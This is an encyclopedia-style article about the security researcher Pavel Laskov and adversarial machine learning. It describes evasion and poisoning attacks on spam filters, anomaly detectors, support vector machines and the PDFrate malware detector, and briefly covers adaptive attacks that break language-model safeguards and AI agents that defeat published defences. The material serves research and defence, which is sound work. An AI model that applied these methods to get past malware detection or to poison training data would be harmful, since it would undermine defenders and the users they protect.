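# Pavel Laskov on the security of learning systems and the arms race between attackers and defenders

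## Who Laskov is and how he came to see learning as a contest

Pavel Laskov is a computer scientist who studies the security of learning systems, meaning software whose decisions come from a model fitted to data. Since 2018 he has held the Hilti Chair of Data and Application Security at the University of Liechtenstein. He began by building learning systems that detect attacks on computer networks, and from about 2007 he also studied how attackers can mislead such systems. In 2012 he published a paper with Battista Biggio and Blaine Nelson on corrupting the data that a widely used learning algorithm learns from. Ten years later the paper won the Test of Time award of the International Conference on Machine Learning, according to the university.

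Laskov has done most of his work on the subject with co-authors. Together they argue that researchers should test a learning system against the best attack on it and state what the attacker knows. They also want the design of learning methods to include security guarantees, which are proved limits on the harm an attacker can do under stated conditions.

### Career

Laskov was born in Moscow in 1971 and studied computer and systems engineering there. He then spent seven years in the United States, where he earned a doctorate in computer science from the University of Delaware in 2001. *Pavel Laskov, Ph.D*, a profile by the Berlin science park Adlershof, says he finished his Moscow diploma in 1994, while the curriculum vitae in the University of Liechtenstein's *Prof. Dr. Pavel Laskov* gives 1996. The earlier date fits better with his seven years in the United States.

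In 2001 he joined Fraunhofer FIRST, a research institute in Adlershof, and led projects there on intrusion detection, the automatic search for signs of attack in network traffic. Security products of the time relied on signatures, patterns that were each typical of one known attack, so they could block an attack only after someone had caught a specimen, derived its signature and sent it to customers. That took time, and the number of new malicious programs counted by security experts rose from 330,000 in 2005 to just under a million in 2006 and about 5.5 million in 2007, according to Adlershof's *Da steckt der Wurm drin*.

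Laskov's project MIND (Machine Learning for Intrusion Detection), which the German research ministry funded, took a different approach. The software turned network packets into points in a geometric space and compared them with one another. Normal packets are common and resemble each other, so the software treated rare, unusual-looking packets as possible attacks. A follow-up project, ReMIND, ran until 2010 and aimed to do this fast enough to stop an attack as it arrived. Such a system can flag an attack that nobody has seen before, which no signature can do. Adlershof also credited the method with a very low rate of false alarms, though without giving a figure. But an attacker can get past the system by making a malicious packet look normal or by changing what the system treats as normal.

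People in this field were used to thinking about both attackers and defenders. In July 2006 Laskov was general chair of DIMVA, a conference in Berlin on detecting intrusions and malicious software. In a contest held alongside it, student teams had to protect a vulnerable server while attacking their rivals' servers, as Adlershof announced in *Viren und Würmer ade!* (2006).

Laskov moved to the University of Tübingen in 2009 on a Heisenberg fellowship from the German Research Foundation, though he had already listed Tübingen as a second affiliation at the start of 2008. He did his best-known work on attacks there. In 2014 he left for Huawei's European research centre in Munich, where he headed a team for "Big Data Threat Analysis". His move ended a project on defence against targeted attacks before it had properly begun, according to the University of Tübingen's *KMU-innovativ-Verbundprojekt*.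 Four years later he took up the chair in Liechtenstein.

### What an opponent does to a learning system

A spam filter shows the problem in its simplest form. Its makers collect many messages that people have already sorted into spam and legitimate mail. A training program then gives each word a weight, which is positive if the word appears mostly in spam and negative if it appears mostly in legitimate mail. To judge a new message, the filter adds up the weights of the words in it and blocks the message if this score reaches a threshold. The score is *f*(*x*) = Σ *wᵢxᵢ*, where *xᵢ* is 1 if word *i* occurs in the message and 0 otherwise, and *wᵢ* is the weight of that word.

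A toy filter has a threshold of 4. The word "cheap" has a weight of +2, "pills" +3, "meeting" −1 and "invoice" −2. A message offering cheap pills scores 5, so the filter blocks it.

Using weights fitted to last month's mail on next month's rests on the assumption that future messages come from the same source, in the statistical sense, as the training messages. In standard theory, both sets are drawn independently from one probability distribution. If that holds and the training set is large enough for the kind of model in use, the error rate on old mail is a good estimate of the error rate on new mail. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Implications of Artificial Intelligence for Cybersecurity* (2019), the security researcher Nicolas Papernot likewise said that, at least conceptually, a model predicts correctly when the test cases come from the same distribution as the training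 data.

Even without spammers, mail changes as people take up new words and subjects, and regular retraining can deal with much of that. But a spammer chooses his changes for their effect on the filter. The distribution of future mail then depends on the filter itself, so a low error rate on old mail is no longer strong evidence that the filter will work well on new mail.

He can do this in two ways. One is evasion, which means altering an input *x* so that an already trained model misclassifies it. If the spammer adds "meeting" and "invoice" to his advertisement, perhaps in small print at the bottom, the score falls from 5 to 2 and the message arrives, though the weights *w* have not changed. The other is poisoning, which means planting manipulated examples in the training data to change *w*. Suppose the spammer spends some weeks sending harmless newsletters that mention pills, and the recipients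 keep them. In the next round of training these count as legitimate mail, and the weight of "pills" drops from +3 to +1. The original advertisement, unchanged, now scores 3 and gets through.

Whether either attack succeeds depends on details missing from the toy example. The spammer may be able to see the weights, or he may only find out which of his messages arrive. He may be able to get many of his own messages into the training set, a few, or none. He may want to deliver one advertisement, or to make the filter so unreliable that people switch it off. A threat model specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge, capabilities and strategy, and the claim that a filter is secure has no definite meaning without one.

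The makers of the filter will respond, perhaps by ignoring words in small print or limiting how far one sender can shift a weight, and the spammer will then look for something else. This cycle, in which each side keeps responding to the other, is the arms race. Laskov's group describes all of cybersecurity as "a technology race between attack and defence" in the University of Liechtenstein's *Security*.

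Neither kind of attack began with Laskov. His university dates the idea of defeating learning-based detection with manipulated data to 2006. It also credits him and his co-authors with the first attack that could bypass a trained model, in 2013. The second claim is too strong, because spam researchers had described ways to get past trained filters in 2004 and 2005, and Laskov cited their papers in 2010.

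### From a workshop to a research programme

Laskov began to treat the contest as a subject of its own in 2007, when he and Richard Lippmann of MIT Lincoln Laboratory organised a workshop at NIPS, the machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS. By then, many researchers had begun applying learning to different security problems. According to NeurIPS's *Machine Learning in Adversarial Environments for Computer Security*, the workshop was meant to look for problems and solutions common to these applications and to find out "if machine learning can indeed work well in adversarial environments", a question that was still open for people building such systems.

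In January 2008 Laskov posted a call for papers for a special issue of the journal *Machine Learning*, which he and Lippmann were guest-editing. The call, *CfP* (Laskov, 2008), gives spam filtering as the "classical example", followed by malicious software, with its "escalating competition between detection and evasion techniques". The editors thought the behaviour of learning systems under attack was "currently not well understood". In their view, earlier work consisted of attacks on particular applications and of algorithms that held up in particular scenarios, and they wanted theory that would apply across applications.

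Some of the questions in the call are precise enough to apply to the toy filter. One is how an adversary can influence the various stages of learning, which for the spammer are the choice of words to count, the training, and the judging of new mail. Another is how much effort he needs to reach a given goal, which one could measure by the number of words he has to add or newsletters he has to send. A third is how much a defence reduces accuracy. A filter that ignores all reassuring words is harder to fool, but it will block more legitimate mail.

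The special issue appeared in 2010 with an editorial by Laskov and Lippmann that gives the most compact statement of their shared outlook. They wrote that if people can make money from something illegal or forbidden, and a learning system stands in the way, they will look for a way around it. The 2008 call had made the same prediction without the economic condition. That condition fits spam, where a message that gets through may earn money. It fits other attackers less well, and the 2007 workshop abstract had named ideological and national conflicts, as well as profit, as motives for hacking.

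Their second claim, which matters more for what a researcher can do, is that constraints on how adversaries can manipulate training and test data make problems in this area "tractable and interesting". For example, a spammer with no constraints could send a message identical to a legitimate one, and no filter could tell the two apart. But a spammer's message has to carry an advertisement, which limits how much he can change it. He also supplies only part of the mail on which the filter trains. Once researchers write down such limits, they can ask what the worst attack within them would be and how much damage it could do. The answer depends on how accurate the limits are, though, and a real attacker may have more freedom than the researchers assumed.

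The four papers in the issue show how broad the subject already was. One set out a taxonomy of attacks on learning systems. Another showed how to design classifiers (models that sort inputs into categories) that still work when an opponent deletes or corrupts some of their input features. A third demonstrated that modern polymorphic engines, programs that rewrite malicious code so that each copy looks different but does the same thing, could get malware past the intrusion detection and antivirus systems then in use. The last presented ways to detect web pages built to manipulate search rankings.

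In their editorial, Laskov and Lippmann listed "predicting the future of the arms races created by adversarial learning" among the problems still to be addressed, together with long-term defensive strategies and algorithms able to cope with internet-scale data. They did not suggest that the arms race was about to end, or take a position on whether it would settle down, favour one side or continue.

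### The case for using learning anyway

The abstract of a talk Laskov gave on 4 February 2013 contains his clearest explanation of why anybody should put learning systems in charge of security if they are this easy to mislead. The University of Münster published it as *Selbstlernende Systeme für die Erkennung von neuartigen IT-Sicherheitsbedrohungen* (2013), or "self-learning systems for the detection of novel IT security threats".

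The abstract argues for learning on two grounds. First, antivirus companies were reporting more than 100,000 new malware samples a day, which made automatic analysis indispensable. The 5.5 million new programs of 2007 come to about 15,000 a day, so the load had grown more than sixfold if the two counts are comparable, which they may not be. Both counts come from the security industry, which sells protection against malware. Second, Stuxnet, a program built to sabotage industrial equipment, and Flame, an espionage tool, were recent cases of professionally developed malware. Laskov took them as evidence that security tools must be ready for attacks nobody has seen before. Learning helps with both problems because it produces decision models automatically, so defenders can adapt their tools quickly.

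The argument from volume seems stronger than the argument from novelty. It shows that people cannot do the work by hand, so the only open question is which automatic method is best. The argument from novelty shows that signatures are not enough, but not that a learning system would have caught Stuxnet, whose makers had good reason to make it inconspicuous. They were not after money, so the case also falls outside the economic condition of 2010.

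Laskov included the weaknesses in his pitch. The abstract names robustness against manipulated data, along with real-time decisions, as a special requirement of IT security, and announces learning algorithms developed to meet it. During his Tübingen years he also gave a guest lecture on adversarial machine learning at the University of Göttingen, in a course that dealt mostly with learning as a tool of defence, for example in detecting intrusions and grouping malicious software. He has kept up both interests. According to the University of Liechtenstein's *Data and Application Security*, his group develops data-driven detection of malware, phishing and network anomalies, and also investigates how attackers can deceive AI models, including those used in high-frequency trading and in managing 5G mobile networks.

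### The record of his views

Most of the evidence for Laskov's own views comes from texts he wrote with others. Nearly all the research papers are joint work, the editorial has two authors, and the report and manifesto from a 2012 workshop at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings, have five. The Münster abstract is one of the few statements attributable to him alone.

The Dagstuhl workshop also brought the subject into the German press. Schloss Dagstuhl's *Machine Learning Methods for Computer Security* (2012) lists a radio interview with Laskov, "Selbstlernende Software" (self-learning software), which SR2 broadcast on 12 September 2012, during the meeting. The journalist Peter Welchering covered the workshop for three outlets. Welchering's *Der Computer schlägt zurück* ("the computer strikes back"), for Deutschlandfunk, had a subtitle suggesting that self-learning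 software could protect against cyberattacks. A piece for the website of the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* had a headline to the effect that the computer gets smarter with every attack, and *Intelligenter Virenschutz für Computer*, for SWR2, was about intelligent virus protection. These headlines all present learning as a defence. The organisers were more cautious in their summary, warning that an adversary can adapt to learning-based methods and reporting that many in the field were uneasy about using them for security at all.

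A brief search found no statement by Laskov on risks from advanced AI in general. In an October 2026 interview with the newspaper Vaterland, *Je sicherer ein Betriebssystem ist, desto höher sind auch die Kosten*, he spoke about how difficult it is to protect the digital world from attackers. The headline refers to ordinary software and means that the more secure an operating system is, the more it costs whoever runs it.

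## Testing a learning system against the best possible attack

A year before the editorial with Lippmann appeared, Laskov and Kloft (2009) proposed in *A framework for quantitative security analysis of machine learning* that researchers first specify how a learning system works and what constraints the attacker faces. They should then compute the optimal attack under those constraints and derive an upper bound on the damage it can do. Marius Kloft, a machine-learning researcher, worked with Laskov on the idea for several years.

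The usual way to test a detector is to run it on a collection of known attacks and report the share it catches. That share is a poor forecast once attackers adapt, because if the detector catches 99 known attacks out of 100, they can use the hundredth every time. An upper bound on the damage an attacker can do within given constraints doesn't depend on a collection. It covers every attack within those constraints, including those nobody has thought of. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact*, compared this kind of analysis to the way cryptographers assess their algorithms.

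Kloft and Laskov (2012) put the point more strongly in the journal version of their main paper on the subject. "Security guarantees cannot be established experimentally", they wrote, because security concerns events that could happen, not only those that happen on average. They also thought no analysis could give meaningful results for every attack in every circumstance, so each analysis has to deal with a specific attack on a specific algorithm.

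### How an attacker drags an average

Their case was online centroid anomaly detection, a very simple method that many intrusion detection systems had used. The detector turns each incoming web request into a point *x* and keeps an average *c* of *n* earlier points. It accepts the request as normal if the distance from *x* to *c* is at most a fixed radius *r*, and otherwise raises an alarm. Traffic changes over time, so the detector updates the average with each request it accepts. In the version easiest to analyse, the new average is *c* + (*x* − *c*)/*n*.

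The attacker has an exploit *A*, a request that takes advantage of a software flaw, and *A* lies outside the radius. He can't change the stored data, but he can send his own requests. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, assumed that he knows the algorithm and the current average. They thought this realistic, since anyone who can watch the same traffic can estimate the average.

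The attacker first sends a harmless request that lies on the line from *c* to *A* at distance *r* from *c*, which is as far towards the exploit as the detector will accept. The average moves by *r*/*n* in that direction and the zone of acceptance moves with it, so the next harmless request can lie a little further out. The attacker repeats this until the zone includes *A*, and then sends the exploit.

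Kloft and Laskov proved that no other choice of requests moves the average faster. After *i* requests, this attack has moved the average by *D* = *i*/*n* radii. If *n* is 1,000 and the exploit lies 0.18 radii outside the zone, 180 requests are enough.

Blaine Nelson and Anthony Joseph had reached a more hopeful result in 2006 for a detector that keeps every data point. Each new point counts for less than the one before, so *D* is at most ln(1 + *i*/*n*). An attacker needs at least 147*n* requests, instead of 5*n*, to move the average by five radii. But a detector with unlimited memory is slow to follow legitimate changes in traffic, and following them is the reason for updating it. The memory also hardly helps against exploits close to the boundary. At 0.18 radii, it raises the number of requests an attacker needs from 180 to about 197.

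Kloft and Laskov also studied other rules for choosing which stored point to discard. One rule drops the point nearest to the new one, which could preserve variety in the data and so make the average harder to shift. Under this rule the attacker has to solve an optimisation problem at every step, but in simulations the average still moved in proportion to the number of requests, and it moved faster when the data had more dimensions. They concluded that an attacker with full control of the data can defeat the detector under any of these rules.

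### What stops the attacker

The result changes if the attacker supplies only a share *ν* of the incoming data. The rest is normal traffic, which pulls the average back towards its original position. When the average is *D* radii away from there, an attack point pushes it 1/*n* further out, and a normal point pulls it back by *D*/*n* on average. The expected change per request is therefore

[*ν* − (1 − *ν*)*D*] / *n*.

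The push stays the same while the pull grows with distance, and they cancel out at *D* = *ν*/(1 − *ν*). The formula in the paper for the expected displacement after *i* requests is

E(*Dᵢ*) = [1 − (1 − (1 − *ν*)/*n*)*ⁱ*] · *ν*/(1 − *ν*),

in which the part in square brackets rises from 0 towards 1. However long the attacker keeps going, the expected displacement never exceeds *ν*/(1 − *ν*). With a 5% share the limit is 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053 radii. With 20% it is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25 radii. The limit is simply the number of attack requests per normal request, one to 19 in the first case and one to four in the second.

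This calculation assumes that the detector goes on accepting all normal requests. In practice some of them fall outside the zone as it moves, the detector rejects them, and they no longer pull the average back. Kloft and Laskov therefore added a cap on false alarms. The operator monitors the share of normal requests that set off an alarm, and if it exceeds a value *α*, he restores a saved safe state and switches off updating for a while. The limit then becomes

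[*ν* + *α*(1 − *ν*)] / [(1 − *ν*)(1 − *α*)].

For *α* = 0.5% this gives 0.058 radii at a 5% share and 0.256 at 20%, so the more realistic model weakens the defender's guarantee only slightly. The defender still needs a limit on the attacker's share as well as the cap on false alarms, because this bound also goes to infinity as *ν* approaches 100%.

A weakness that seems more serious is that the proof assumes normal traffic keeps the same distribution throughout the attack, even though the detector discards old data because normal traffic changes. If the traffic happened to drift towards the exploit, the attacker would have less work to do than the formula implies.

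### The test on web traffic

Kloft and Laskov tested this on 2,950 normal web requests recorded at Fraunhofer FIRST and 69 attacks from 20 classes, which they generated with Metasploit, a toolkit for testing how easy a system is to break into. They described each request by the three-byte sequences in it. The detector did very well in a conventional test, with attacks mixed into normal requests. It scored 0.987 on a measure where 1 is perfect, counting only false-alarm rates of up to 1%.

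Kloft and Laskov then ran a poisoning attack for one exploit from each class, with full control of the data and a detector trained on 250 requests. Every exploit got through after the attacker had overwritten at most 35% of the training points. The average moved about half as fast as in the simplest version of the theory, which they attributed to the approximations needed to turn ideal attack points into real requests. An attacker has to find a string of bytes that is close to the ideal point and that the web server will process without an error, and the strings Kloft and Laskov built could be conspicuously long.

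For the attacker with limited control, they used 1,000 training requests and measured how far each class of exploit lay outside the zone. The distances ranged from 0.058 to 0.179 radii. Solving the formula for *ν* gives the share of traffic the attacker needs, which ranged from 5.5% to 15.2%. He would fail with all 20 exploits if he had 5% of the traffic and succeed with all of them if he had 20%. They also simulated one exploit, an attack on Microsoft's IIS web server. The formula gave a threshold of 15.2%, and in the simulation the attack failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%.

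That is a very close fit, though for a single exploit and traffic from a single site. The protection the threshold offers depends on the site. Kloft and Laskov argued that generating such a share of the traffic on a highly visible site would be too expensive for a criminal who wants to make money. On a site with 1,000 normal requests a day, however, about 180 more from the attacker would be enough for the most distant exploit. Kloft and Laskov did not consider a limit on the attacker's share sufficient protection by itself.

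### Poisoning a support vector machine

An average is about the simplest thing a system can learn. According to the University of Liechtenstein, Laskov, Biggio and Nelson were all working in Tübingen in 2011 when they wondered whether manipulated data could also defeat the much more complex algorithms in mainstream use. They chose the support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes of examples with a boundary and tries to leave as wide a margin as possible on either side. Only the examples on the edge of the margin, inside it or on the wrong side of the boundary determine where the boundary runs.

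Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012), considered an attacker who adds one example *x_c* with a wrong label to the training data and wants to choose it so that the classifier makes as many mistakes as possible. He measures his success on a validation set, a separate batch of correctly labelled examples, by the quantity

*L*(*x_c*) = Σ*ₖ* max(0, 1 − *yₖ f*(*xₖ*)).

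Here *yₖ* is the correct class of validation example *k*, written as +1 or −1, and *f*(*xₖ*) is the example's score from a machine trained with *x_c* in the data. An example adds nothing to the sum if it lies far enough on the correct side of the boundary. Otherwise, it adds more the further its score moves in the wrong direction.

The attacker can't try every possible *x_c* when each one is an image with hundreds of pixels. Instead, the attacker can calculate the gradient of *L*, the direction in which a small change to *x_c* raises the validation error fastest. This calculation is difficult because any change to *x_c* also moves the boundary. Biggio and colleagues solved this with the equations that every optimal support vector machine must satisfy. As long as the same examples determine the boundary, it moves smoothly with *x_c*, and the equations can be used to calculate how much.

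The attacker copies an example from one class and gives it the label of the other. He trains the machine with it, computes the gradient of the error, moves the example a small step in that direction and updates the machine. He repeats this until the error has almost stopped rising, which means he has reached a local peak, though it may not be the highest one.

The three first tried the method on artificial data in two dimensions, where they could map the error for every position of the attack point and see that the method had found a good peak. They then trained machines on 100 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, to tell 7 from 1, 9 from 8 and 4 from 0. In the runs they showed, a single attack image raised the error rate from between 2% and 5% to between 15% and 20%. The changes to the images were recognisable. For example, a 7 labelled "1" gradually lost its slant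 and came to look more like a 1. Adding more attack images raised the error further, although results varied a lot from run to run. A hundred images is a very small training set, so one image has more influence than it would in most real systems.

They assumed that the attacker knows the learning algorithm and all of the training data. They conceded that knowing all of the training data is generally unrealistic, but pointed out that an attacker could collect similar data and that the assumption yields a worst-case analysis. The attacker also chooses the label of his example, which they called an important practical limitation. A spammer, for example, can send any message he likes, but the recipients decide whether it counts as spam.

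The paper does not take the last step of the 2009 framework, which is to put an upper bound on the damage. Its attack is probably close to the best possible, and one successful attack is enough to show that a system is vulnerable. Without the bound, though, the paper could not have shown that the system was safe. Even if the error had stayed at 5%, a better search for attack points might still have found a more damaging one.

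The committee for the 2022 ICML Test of Time award called *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* one of the earliest and most impactful papers on poisoning, according to AIhub's *#ICML2022 Test of Time award announced* (2022). Biggio claims in *Talks*, a list of his lectures, that it was the first paper to propose any gradient-based attack on machine learning. Such attacks later became the main tool for testing image classifiers.

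### Defences that failed once somebody attacked them properly

The best evidence for Laskov and Kloft's position comes from this later work on images, most of which studies evasion through small changes to a picture. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues noted in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that even systems that beat humans on ordinary pictures can drop to the level of random guessing when attacked. Tests on ordinary pictures don't reveal this weakness.

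Researchers proposed many defences and tested them against existing attacks. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner's *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) set a stricter standard, under which anyone proposing a defence should also try an adaptive attack. Such an attack is built after the defence is complete, with knowledge of how it works, and is restricted only by the threat model. If the defence later changes, the attack must account for the change.

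They also recommended combining attacks image by image. Suppose one attack fools a classifier on 40 images out of 100 and another fools it on 40 different ones. Each attack alone lowers accuracy to 60%, but an attacker who can use either one lowers it to 20%.

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues tested thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences and got around all of them. Earlier attempts to evaluate these defences against adaptive attacks had been incomplete. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen. According to *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards* (2026), attackers who optimise against the actual defence have also repeatedly broken language-model safeguards that had withstood a fixed set of attacks.

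This strongly supports the claim that surviving a collection of known attacks is poor evidence of security. The thirteen defences were not a random sample, so we can't infer from them how many published defences would fail, but their designers had tried harder than most to test them properly. There is weaker support for Laskov and Kloft's view that a system should be tested against the optimal attack, with a bound on what that attack can achieve. The 2018 standard requires only a serious attempt by a well-informed attacker, and most of these studies could deliver far less than Laskov and Kloft wanted.

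### When the best attack is out of reach

Without a bound, a failed attack is weak evidence that a system is robust, because the attack itself may have been faulty. A gradient-based attack changes the input in small steps, each in a direction that improves the attack's objective. If a defence makes the gradient close to zero, the attack gets stuck even when a successful input is close by. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, 2021) describes several such failures, two of them previously unknown and common in popular attack software, and six automatic checks for detecting them.

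Biggio's group returned to the problem in *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026). The standard tests report how many inputs a model still classifies correctly when an attacker may change each input by a given amount. The paper pointed out that a high score may reflect a strong defence or just a weak attack, and that the tests can't distinguish between the two. An attack that succeeds with a certain change shows only that the smallest successful change is no larger, so the measured robustness can be too high but never too low.

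Their remedy is to run many attacks and keep the smallest successful change that any of them finds for each input. They then pick a combination of attacks that comes close to this result with less computation, within a set limit. When changes were measured by straight-line distance, their combination did at least as well as AutoAttack, the usual set of four attacks, on 12 of 13 defences, and it used less computation. Raising the limit brings the estimate closer to the best result of the whole pool. This is a much better experiment, but it does not give the upper bound that Laskov and Kloft had in mind, because the pool contains only known attacks and an unknown one could do better.

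A strong attack doesn't guarantee a sound test either. In *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a study of guardrails for language models, the same defence under the same attack showed a clear benefit in three of four cases or in none, depending on what text the defence could read during scoring, and no adaptive attack would have revealed the error.

Large models raise a more basic difficulty, because the optimal attack may be impossible to compute or even to define. In "Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress", Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared large language models with the image classifiers of the previous decade. For an image classifier, "misclassify this picture" was a precise goal, and automated search found stronger attacks than people did. For a language model, the goal may be a "harmful" answer, which has no formal definition. Text also can't be changed in the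 tiny steps that gradient methods need, and the number of possible inputs is practically unlimited. When the paper was written, human experts were still finding stronger attacks than automated search did.

The cost of training also limits poisoning experiments. Biggio and colleagues could update their classifier after every small step of the attack because it was trained on only about a hundred images. A single training run for a large language model can cost millions of dollars, so researchers often can't afford to train even an unpoisoned model for comparison. Companies also change their models without notice, which makes tests hard to repeat.

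Adaptive attacks may require less human effort in future. Tramèr and colleagues insisted in 2020 that they cannot be automated. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could break published defences without help. Their agent broke 75% of the defences written as exercises but only 13% of those from real research code. Models have since become much better at such work, so these scores are out of date, but they already contradicted the idea that every adaptive attack needs a human expert.

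None of this makes tests on past attacks more trustworthy. Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but they see hardly any improvement in the worst case, which is what Laskov and Kloft cared about. For scientific work, they recommend small, formally defined problems on which researchers can measure progress. The centroid detector was one such problem. Rando and colleagues also discuss the opposing view, that the field gave up these toy problems because it had begun to deal with real attackers, who are not bound by convenient constraints.

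## Stating what the attacker knows and can do

Suppose a malware detector catches 95% of the files that attackers have altered to get past it. That is impressive if the attackers had a copy of the detector and weeks to study it, but it means very little if they only knew that a detector existed. The success of an attack "crucially depends on the amount of knowledge available to an attacker", as Šrndić and Laskov (2014) wrote in *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*.

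Most successful attacks published by then assumed that the attacker knew the trained model completely. An operator who kept his model private could argue that such attacks didn't concern him. Three studies that Laskov co-wrote between 2013 and 2022 tested how much protection this gives.

### Attacking a copy of the detector

The first study came from eight researchers in Cagliari, Potsdam and Tübingen. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, considered a detector that gives each file *x* a score *g*(*x*) and raises an alarm if the score is zero or more. The attacker has a malicious file *x*₀ and looks for the altered version with the lowest score:

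minimise *g*(*x*) subject to *d*(*x*, *x*₀) ≤ *d*ₘₐₓ.

Here *d* measures how much the attacker has changed the file, and *d*ₘₐₓ is the most he can change it. He tries to get the file's score far below zero, because the operator could move the threshold slightly and stop a file that only just passes.

An attacker with perfect knowledge has the trained model and can work with *g* directly. An attacker with limited knowledge knows which features the detector measures and what type of algorithm it uses, but has neither the trained model nor its training data. He collects other files, has the detector label them and trains a substitute model on them. He then attacks the substitute and hopes the result also fools the original detector.

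Biggio, Corona and colleagues tried both attackers on PDF files, which are often used to spread malware. They trained detectors on half of a set of 500 malicious and 500 harmless files. The detectors counted about 100 keywords that describe a file's structure. The attacker could add keywords but not remove them, since removal can corrupt the file. With the false-alarm rate fixed at 0.5%, an attacker with perfect knowledge almost always got past a linear support vector machine after adding five to ten keywords. A support vector machine with a curved boundary was harder to evade. An attacker with limited knowledge, who trained a substitute detector on only 100 files, did only slightly worse than one with perfect knowledge.

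Neural networks at first seemed much more robust, mostly because the attack got stuck in regions where their scores hardly change. When the researchers changed the attack to also favor files that resemble harmless ones, it succeeded far more often, whether the attacker had perfect or limited knowledge.

The limited attacker still knew a lot. He also drew his 100 files from the same collection as the detector's training files, whereas a real attacker would probably have less representative data.

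### What the 2013 attack added

The 2013 paper contradicts the University of Liechtenstein's claim that this attack was the first to bypass a trained model. It says that earlier work had addressed evasion at test time, though only for linear classifiers and for those in which one class occupies a convex region (one without dents). *Wild Patterns* (2017), Biggio and Roli's history of the field, says that the first evasion attacks on linear classifiers used spam filtering as their running example.

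The new part was a general method for any classifier whose score changes smoothly with its input, including neural networks. WU Wien (2022) made a narrower version of the claim in a biographical note for a lecture by Laskov, saying that he "co-designed the first proof-of-concept attacks against mainstream AI algorithms" and naming neural networks and support vector machines. That is much closer to what the 2012 and 2013 papers achieved.

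### The PDFrate study

Šrndić and Laskov next attacked PDFrate, a detector that somebody else had built. It was an online research service to which anyone could submit a PDF file. PDFrate measured 202 features of the file, such as its size and the length of the author's name, and passed them to a random forest of 1,000 decision trees. The score was the percentage of trees that voted "malicious".

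Šrndić and Laskov classified attackers by whether they know much or little about each of three things: the features, the training data and the classification algorithm. Of the eight possible combinations, the researchers studied the four in which the attacker knows the features, because they knew of no technique for attacking without them. Even then the attacker's knowledge was incomplete, because PDFrate's designers had described only 135 of the 202 features. Šrndić and Laskov's software could alter 68 features.

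An attacker without the original training data used 10,000 PDF files collected elsewhere. If he didn't know the algorithm, he trained a support vector machine as a substitute. He prepared every file offline and submitted only the finished version. One type of attack made the malicious file imitate a harmless one. The other type used the 2013 gradient method, which does not work on a random forest.

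The test used 100 malicious files that were already in PDFrate's training data, which should have made them particularly hard to disguise. Before the attack, PDFrate gave 97 of them a score of 100%. Šrndić and Laskov used a separate analysis service to check that the altered files were still malicious.

| What the attacker knew well | Most effective attack tested | Median score after the attack |
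|---|---|---|
| Features only | Gradient method on a substitute | 33–34% |
| Features and algorithm | Imitation | 37% |
| Features and training data | Gradient method on a substitute | 29% |
| Features, training data and algorithm | Imitation | 28% |

If PDFrate had classified files scoring 50% or more as malicious, at least three quarters of the altered files would have passed in each of these cases. An attacker who knew both the features and the algorithm did slightly worse than one who knew only the features, because Šrndić and Laskov tested only imitation for the better-informed attacker. A real attacker could have ignored what he knew about the algorithm and used the gradient method on a substitute.

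Full knowledge lowered the median score by only about six points compared with knowing the features alone. Attacks prepared on the substitute, a support vector machine trained on the other files, still worked even though it classified only 61% of PDFrate's training files correctly. The real training data mainly helped the attacker predict how well his attack would work. With other data, his copy of the random forest gave the altered files a median score of about 18%, while PDFrate gave them 37%. With the real data, his copy gave them 29% and PDFrate gave them 28%.

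PDFrate was a convenient target because its designers had documented it well and its model was never retrained. Šrndić and Laskov acknowledged that the features of more prominent detectors were unknown or much harder to control, and they didn't expect exactly the same results elsewhere. The study also corrected their opinion from 2013, recounted in *Wild Patterns*, that detectors with nonlinear boundaries would resist evasion.

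### A defence against the wrong attack

PDFrate's designers, Charles Smutz and Angelos Stavrou, expected attackers to disguise malicious files by giving the most important features random values typical of harmless files. Their defence was to alter some of the malicious training examples in the same way, so the model would learn to recognise the disguise. Šrndić and Laskov called this vaccination and tested it on a local copy of PDFrate because they didn't know whether the online service used it.

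Vaccination worked very well against the attack Smutz and Stavrou had in mind, but it gave no protection against Šrndić and Laskov's imitation attack, which reduced detection accuracy to below 10%. When Šrndić and Laskov vaccinated the model with examples of the imitation attack, it became resistant to that attack. They concluded that the defence works against any attack the defender predicts correctly, but that it is unrealistic to expect correct predictions.

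Smutz and Stavrou had simulated the expected attack by changing the numbers that describe a file. When Šrndić and Laskov tried to produce real files with those numbers, changing one feature altered others, and the attack was largely ineffective. Smutz and Stavrou had defended against it because their threat model left out this limit on what an attacker can do.

Šrndić and Laskov saw no way to prevent evasion of detectors that rely on hand-picked features except to hide a critical mass of knowledge about those features. This goes against the usual distrust of secrecy in computer security. Their own results give little reason to rely on secrecy, because they evaded PDFrate even though it kept a third of its features secret. They also suggested alternatives, such as features closer to the malicious code itself.

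### An attacker who cannot see the model

In 2022 Laskov's group studied an attacker with much less access. 5G mobile networks have to share limited radio capacity among many devices, and engineers expect learning systems to do part of this work. These systems would run inside the operator's network, so an outsider would have to break in to get white-box access (full knowledge of a model's internals) or even black-box access (the ability to see its outputs). But anyone with a subscription can connect a phone, and what the phone does becomes part of the data the model uses to make decisions.

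Apruzzese, Vladimirov and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Networks*, called this attacker "myopic" because he sees no further than his own device. Laskov was one of the four authors. The attacker wants to harm the network's operators, who may face penalties if service falls below the agreed quality. He knows some of the features the model uses, perhaps from technical reports. He fully controls his own devices and nothing else, so he guesses.

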